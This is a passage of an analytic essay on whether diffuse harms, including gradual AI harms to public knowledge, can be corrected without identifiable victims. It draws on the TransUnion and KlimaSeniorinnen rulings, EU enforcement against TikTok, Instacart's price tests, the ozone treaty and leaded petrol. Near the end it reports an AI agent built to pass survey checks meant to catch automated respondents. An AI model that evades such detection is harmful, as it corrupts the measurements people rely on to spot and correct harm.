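Some ways of correcting a harm do not start with an injured person. An association may sue on other people's behalf, a regulator may enforce a duty that a company has neglected, or researchers may measure a loss that nobody had noticed. The third premise is that these routes cannot do what identifiable victims have done. The SyRI case is evidence against that premise, because organisations brought most of it, but a single ruling doesn't show how much these routes can achieve. The hardest test is whether any of them has stopped a system its owner badly wanted to keep.

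### Associations and individuals in court

American federal courts are a poor place to bring a case about a diffuse harm. The leading recent decision is the U.S. Supreme Court's *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021). TransUnion, a credit reporting agency, used software to check people against a government list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other serious criminals. The software compared only first and last names, so it marked thousands of ordinary people as a "potential match". Sergio Ramirez learned he had been marked when a car dealer refused to sell him a car.

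A jury awarded more than $60 million to a class of 8,185 people. The Supreme Court decided that only 1,853 of them could claim damages for the false alerts, because TransUnion had sent their reports to businesses. The other 6,332 had the same kind of alert in their files, but no business had received it during the months the case covered. The court compared them to someone whose enemy writes a defamatory letter and leaves it in a desk drawer.

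All 8,185 people were identifiable, since TransUnion had their names on file, but 6,332 of them had not suffered a "concrete" harm. Concrete harms include lost money, physical injury, and less tangible harms that closely resemble ones American courts have long recognised, such as damage to a reputation. Congress can give people a right to sue over a harm that already exists, but it cannot make something harmful by passing a law. A shopper who lost a dollar would therefore have standing to sue, but a voter who had become slightly worse at judging the news probably would not.

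The ruling mainly concerned compensation. The rule for court orders to stop a practice is more relevant to reversals and slightly less strict, because a person can ask for one before the harm happens. But the risk must be "sufficiently imminent and substantial", and a decline over twenty years is hardly imminent.

In a 5–4 decision, the court left the general enforcement of federal law to the executive branch, reasoning that private claimants do not answer to voters. *No Concrete Harm, No Standing*, a summary by the law firm Akin Gump, describes the main dissent, in which Justice Clarence Thomas argued that legislatures and juries should make such policy judgements. State courts can follow looser rules, and state attorneys general can enforce consumer laws without an injured customer, as they have done against Meta.

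The European Court of Human Rights reached almost the opposite result in April 2024, in *Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland*. Four older women and an association of more than 2,500 women aged 64 and over argued that Switzerland was doing too little about climate change. Heatwaves are especially dangerous for older women, but nobody can predict who will die in one. Even after a death, a doctor often can't tell whether the patient would have survived a cooler summer.

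The court rejected the four women's own claims. An individual had to show unusually intense exposure to the effects of climate change and a pressing need for protection, and none of the four did. But the association could sue without showing that any of its members would have qualified alone. Greenpeace's *Victory for Swiss Senior Women for Climate Protection* reports that the court found violations of the right to private and family life and of the right to a court. A court can therefore find that a state has violated human rights without recognising any individual as a victim.

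The exception is narrow. ESCR-Net's *Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland* notes that the court does not generally allow lawsuits on behalf of the public at large. The association had to exist to protect people from climate change and be able to represent them. The judges justified the looser rule by the special nature of climate change, and they could also rely on decades of climate science. An association for people misinformed by chatbots would need another exception and would have much less evidence to offer.

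The ruling has also achieved less than the SyRI case did. The Dutch court could stop a particular system, whereas the Strasbourg court let Switzerland choose its own measures. In June 2024 the Swiss parliament declared that the country was already doing enough, and the government said much the same that August.

### A duty to look for harm

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires large internet companies to look for harm themselves. Its strictest rules cover platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. At least once a year, these companies must assess the "systemic risks" of their services and take steps to reduce them. The listed risks include effects on elections, public debate, public health and users' mental wellbeing, so the law covers several gradual harms that supposedly lack victims.

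The European Commission, which enforces these rules, can open a case without a complaint. It must show that a company assessed a risk badly or did too little about it, but it does not have to find anyone the service has hurt.

The first case to end this way concerned TikTok Lite, an app that TikTok launched in France and Spain in April 2024. Users earned points for watching videos, liking them and inviting friends. Companies must assess the risks of a major new feature before they launch it, and TikTok had not submitted an assessment. According to the European Commission's *TikTok commits to permanently withdraw TikTok Lite Rewards programme from the EU* (2024), the Commission opened proceedings on 22 April and warned that it might suspend the rewards. TikTok suspended them two days later, and on 5 August, 105 days after the case began, it made a binding commitment never to bring them back.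 The Independent (2024) reported that TikTok did not concede that it had broken the law.

TikTok reversed course quickly, without an identifiable victim. Nobody had to show that even one user had become addicted. But the Commission's task was unusually easy, because it is simple to prove that a document is missing, and TikTok could drop an experiment that had run for only a few weeks in two countries without changing its main app.

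The Commission's investigation of TikTok's main app began two months earlier, in February 2024, and has gone much more slowly. The Commission issued its first preliminary finding on the app's design two years later, concluding that features such as infinite scroll could put users into "autopilot mode" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*). TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless". In July the Commission reached a similar preliminary view of Instagram and Facebook (Euronews, 2026, *EU demands Facebook and Instagram dismantle 'addictive' design features*).

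On 6 November 2026 the European Commission objected to the way TikTok chooses videos. Its *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* explains that the more someone interacts with videos about sadness or body image, the more of them the feed recommends. Chan's *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules* (2026) reports that the Commission wants TikTok to stop using viewing time to decide what to recommend and to give more weight to what users say they want. TikTok calls the findings inaccurate and can respond before the Commission makes a final decision.

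Officials told reporters that they knew of no regulator that had taken such action against an engagement-based recommendation system. *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* (Martin, 2026) also reports that TikTok had identified some of the problems in its own risk assessments. In that respect the law worked as its drafters intended, since the company had to write down a risk and the regulator could then ask why it had not done more.

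These cases could help adults, whom the American lawsuits left out, because the Commission's objection to TikTok's For You feed isn't limited to teenagers, as the New Mexico order and Meta's settlement are. TikTok could also be fined up to 6% of its parent company's sales. ByteDance reportedly hoped for sales of up to $186 billion in 2025, which would put the maximum fine at about $11 billion. But more than two and a half years after the investigation began, the Commission has yet to make TikTok change the feed, the part of the business the company most wants to keep.

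The November case is also relevant to the argument by the Swedish agency Kommerskollegium that European rules overlook gradual harm from lawful design. Recommending videos by viewing time is lawful, but the Commission can still object that TikTok neglected the risks. The agency wants regulators to make better use of existing laws, with more access to companies' data and better tools for assessing risk. It does not ask for new laws. The cases closest to a decision concern mental health and children. In December 2024, after Romania annulled a presidential vote, the Commission opened a case on TikTok and election risks. Cases like this will better test whether the law can protect public knowledge.

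### Instacart's price tests

People other than regulators can also investigate a harm that nobody has noticed. Instacart, an American grocery delivery company, offered retailers AI-enabled software that tested how much customers would pay by showing them different prices for the same item. On its website, the company assured retailers that "End shoppers are not aware that they're in an experiment" and described the price changes as negligible.

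A shopper who saw $4.79 for a dozen eggs could not know that someone else saw $3.99. In September 2025, the campaign group Groundwork Collaborative, the testing organisation Consumer Reports and the news organisation More Perfect Union compared prices by having volunteers put the same 18 to 20 items from the same shop into their online baskets at the same time and send in screenshots. Of the 437 people who took part, 193 sent complete enough data to use.

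Groundwork Collaborative's *Same Cart Different Price* (2025) reports that 74% of the items had more than one price, and some had five. One basket from a Seattle supermarket cost some volunteers $114.34 and others $123.93. The totals for identical baskets varied by about 7% on average.

The report estimates that this could make a difference of $1,200 a year to a family of four. But that would require one family to get the highest price every week and another to get the lowest. The researchers tested each volunteer only once, and found no sign that age, race, gender, income or past use of Instacart explained who paid more. If the high and low prices fell at random, good and bad weeks would mostly cancel out. For a family that spends $335 a week, the typical gap between its yearly bill and the average would be about

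$335 × (7%/2) × √52 ≈ $85

That is about 0.5% of the family's yearly spending on groceries. The volunteers had not lost even this much, because they stopped before paying.

The results came out on 9 December 2025. According to Consumer Reports' *Instacart Stops Pricing Tests on Its Platform Amid Outrage From Customers*, a senator announced a bill against personalised prices that day, at least a dozen members of Congress wrote to the company or the Federal Trade Commission, and Reuters reported that the commission had begun an investigation. Instacart ended the price tests on 22 December, although no court or regulator had ordered it to.

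This is good evidence against the third premise in cases where a company needs its customers' trust and the loss is in dollars. Olson's theory suggests that no shopper would pay for such a study to recover $85, but members and charitable foundations support Consumer Reports, so the study did not depend on any shopper's self-interest. But the reversal was only partial, because Instacart still lets retailers test different discounts on different customers, who can therefore still pay different prices for the same item.

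Researchers could study chatbots in the same way, by having several hundred people ask the same political question at the same moment. This would show whether a chatbot gave different people different facts, but not whether it was slowly becoming less accurate for everybody, because all the volunteers would get equally bad answers. To detect that decline, researchers would need records from earlier years.

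### The ozone layer

The strongest historical case of correcting harm to statistical victims depended on old records. The ozone layer absorbs ultraviolet light, which can cause skin cancer. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, were drifting up to the ozone layer. Sunlight would break them apart there and release chlorine, and a single chlorine atom could destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. Nobody who later developed skin cancer could have traced it to a particular spray can or manufacturer.

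The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, before anyone had measured damage to the ozone layer. Wider action followed the discovery of the ozone hole. In 1985 Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that October ozone levels over their station had fallen by about a third. The Survey had been measuring ozone there since the 1950s, long before anyone suspected CFCs. An American satellite had recorded the same low values, but the software that processed its data had flagged them as probable errors.

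Two dozen countries signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, before scientists had firmly established that CFCs caused the ozone hole. The treaty required them to halve their use of the main CFCs. Later amendments required a complete phase-out by 1996 in richer countries and by 2010 in the rest, and every member of the United Nations has joined. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimates that the treaty will prevent about 2.3 million deaths from skin cancer among Americans born between 1890 and 2100, though nobody will ever know whose deaths it prevented.

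Three things made ozone loss easier to solve than most problems. Scientists had instruments to measure the loss and a baseline from before the damage. A few chemical companies made nearly all CFCs, so governments knew whom to regulate. Those companies could also develop substitutes. DuPont, the largest producer, resisted regulation for years, but in 1988 it announced that it would stop making CFCs, and it expected to sell the replacements.

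Like CFCs, the most popular AI models are made by a handful of companies. However, a company that has published a model for anyone to download cannot recall it. Finding acceptable substitutes is a bigger difficulty. People who own a refrigerator don't care which gas is inside it, but many users of an agreeable chatbot or a personalised feed like the feature that may be doing the damage, as the protests over the removal of GPT-4o showed. The greatest difference is that nobody has a comparable baseline for measuring changes in public knowledge.

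The ozone hole was also a sudden and vivid discovery, so the treaty does not show that governments would have acted as firmly on a steady decline of a few per cent per decade. The 1978 ban on CFCs in spray cans is better evidence that they would, because the government acted on a theory about gradual damage. But the ban covered only the uses that were easiest to give up.

### Public rights and wider disclosure

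Smuha proposes applying some of the tools of environmental law to AI. Before a public authority buys an AI system that could affect rights, democracy or the rule of law, it would publish an assessment of those effects and invite anyone to comment. An independent agency would monitor AI's long-term effects on society, as the European Environment Agency does for pollution. Any member of the public could request information about the government's AI systems, or go to court if an authority had skipped the assessment or broken the rules, without having to show that they had been harmed.

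The last proposal follows the Aarhus Convention, a 1998 treaty that gives the public such rights over environmental decisions. It would directly address the problem that the 6,332 people in the TransUnion case faced. Smuha also suggests extending these rights to private systems that shape public life, such as social media, as far as trade secrets allow.

European law has adopted part of this. Smuha criticised the draft AI Act of 2021 because it gave neither citizens nor campaign groups a right to complain to the authorities. Under the final version, passed in 2024, any person or organisation can complain if they have grounds to suspect a breach, even if it has not harmed them. But the Act did not create an agency to track how AI affects, for example, the rule of law over a decade.

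For gradual harms, that agency may be the most important of Smuha's proposals, because a right to sue is of little use without evidence. It would also be difficult to run. Damage to the rule of law is hard to measure, so she suggests breaking it into parts that researchers can score, as the World Justice Project does in its index of countries. Such an index might show that a country's courts were getting worse, but not whether AI was responsible.

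Companies could also be required to disclose both the risks that matter to investors and any serious harm they do to others, even if that harm costs the company nothing. Allmendinger and colleagues argue for this approach, known as "double materiality".

They cite two reasons to expect that publicity would change behaviour. After American mining companies had to put their safety records in their financial reports, injuries at their mines fell. After an independent audit published gaps in the accuracy of AI companies' systems between groups of people, the companies narrowed those gaps. In both cases, however, somebody had already counted the failures. A company that has to describe its effect on public knowledge could write a vague paragraph without measuring anything. European sustainability reports already follow the double standard, but they have no topic devoted to AI.

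Allmendinger and colleagues see fines as another solution. If regulators punish a harm heavily enough, it becomes a risk to investors, so companies have to disclose it even under current rules. Britain's communications regulator can fine online services up to 10% of their worldwide revenue, and the AI Act allows fines of up to 7% for prohibited practices. But the government institutes that test AI models for safety can't fine anyone.

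| Route | Who can start it | What they must show | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal lawsuit for damages | Someone with a concrete injury | The injury, and that the defendant caused it | TransUnion owed nothing for 6,332 of the false alerts |
| European human rights case on climate | A suitable association | That the state did too little | A ruling, but little change in Swiss policy |
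| Digital Services Act | The Commission | That a company neglected a risk | TikTok Lite's rewards withdrawn, main feeds undecided |
| Public test of a product | Anyone with enough volunteers | Nothing in law, but enough to alarm the public | Instacart ended its price tests |
| Treaty on CFCs | Governments | Enough to persuade other governments | CFCs phased out worldwide |
| Disclosure of harm to others | Lawmakers | Not applicable | Fewer injuries in mines, untested for AI |

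The third premise is false as a general claim, because several of these routes have stopped harmful products without an identifiable victim. But TikTok and Instacart gave up features they could easily do without, and DuPont had something else to sell. None of these routes has yet made an AI company give up a profitable core product that its users like.

### Whether gradual harm would weaken the people who correct it

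All of these methods need someone who can measure the harm independently and an institution that can act on the result. Defenders of the third premise can reply that gradual AI harm might weaken both. Officials who rely on AI might lose the ability to check it, and a public that can no longer agree on facts might ignore a correct warning. Pollution has rarely had this effect. The loss of ozone, for example, did not make ozone harder to measure.

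A simple calculation shows why this matters. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that institutions have a 10% chance each year of correcting a harm. The chance that they still have not done so after 20 years is

0.9²⁰ ≈ 12%

and it keeps falling towards zero. Now suppose that the harm reduces the yearly chance by a tenth each year, from 10% to 9%, then 8.1% and so on. The chance that the harm is still uncorrected after 20 years rises to about 40%, and it never falls below 36%, however long people wait. In the first case correction is only a matter of time, while in the second there is a substantial chance that it never comes.

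The evidence does not yet show which case is closer to the truth. Neither Hartzog and Silbey's argument nor the Polish colonoscopy study shows that a regulator or court has become worse at correcting harm because of AI.

The evidence is firmer for a threat to online surveys, which are a cheap and obvious way to track what the public knows. In 2025 the political scientist Sean Westwood built an AI agent that filled in online surveys and passed 99.8% of the questions designed to catch careless or automated respondents. Such agents could fill surveys with invented answers, though Westwood did not show that this is already common. Researchers could still interview people in person, at greater cost.

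Companies and governments also threaten independent measurement. In 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool that researchers and reporters used to track how stories spread on Facebook. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to its data. Later that month the American government barred entry to Thierry Breton, the former commissioner who had announced the end of TikTok Lite's rewards. These events show that the institutions are under pressure, but ordinary commercial and political motives explain them without any decline caused by AI.

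AI can also strengthen measurement. Allmendinger and colleagues used it to sort far more incidents and company filings than a small team could have read with the same care. The Commission's cases also became more ambitious during 2026. So far, the institutions that correct harm without needing a victim show no clear sign of the decline predicted in the reply, though this may not last.

Leaded petrol is a historical test case, because it slowly damaged the minds of a whole population. Children who breathed the fumes lost a little intelligence on average, but no parent could tell how much their own child had lost. American companies began selling the fuel in the 1920s, and for about forty years a laboratory funded by the industry did most of the research on its safety. This supports the fear that those who profit from a harm may control how it is measured. Independent scientists eventually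 provided better evidence. The United States began to reduce the lead in petrol in the 1970s and banned it in cars on the road in 1996. Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021.

McFarland, Hauer and Reuben (2022) estimated that lead from petrol had lowered the IQ of Americans alive in 2015 by an average of 2.6 points. Many of the officials and voters who ended its use had been exposed to it themselves, so a mild, general loss of ability did not prevent correction, though correction took decades. Kulveit and colleagues fear a different kind of weakness, in which AI might eventually make people's work and taxes unnecessary to their government. Governments still depended on both when people got rid of leaded petrol, so that case provides no evidence about whether people could correct a harm once governments no longer did.
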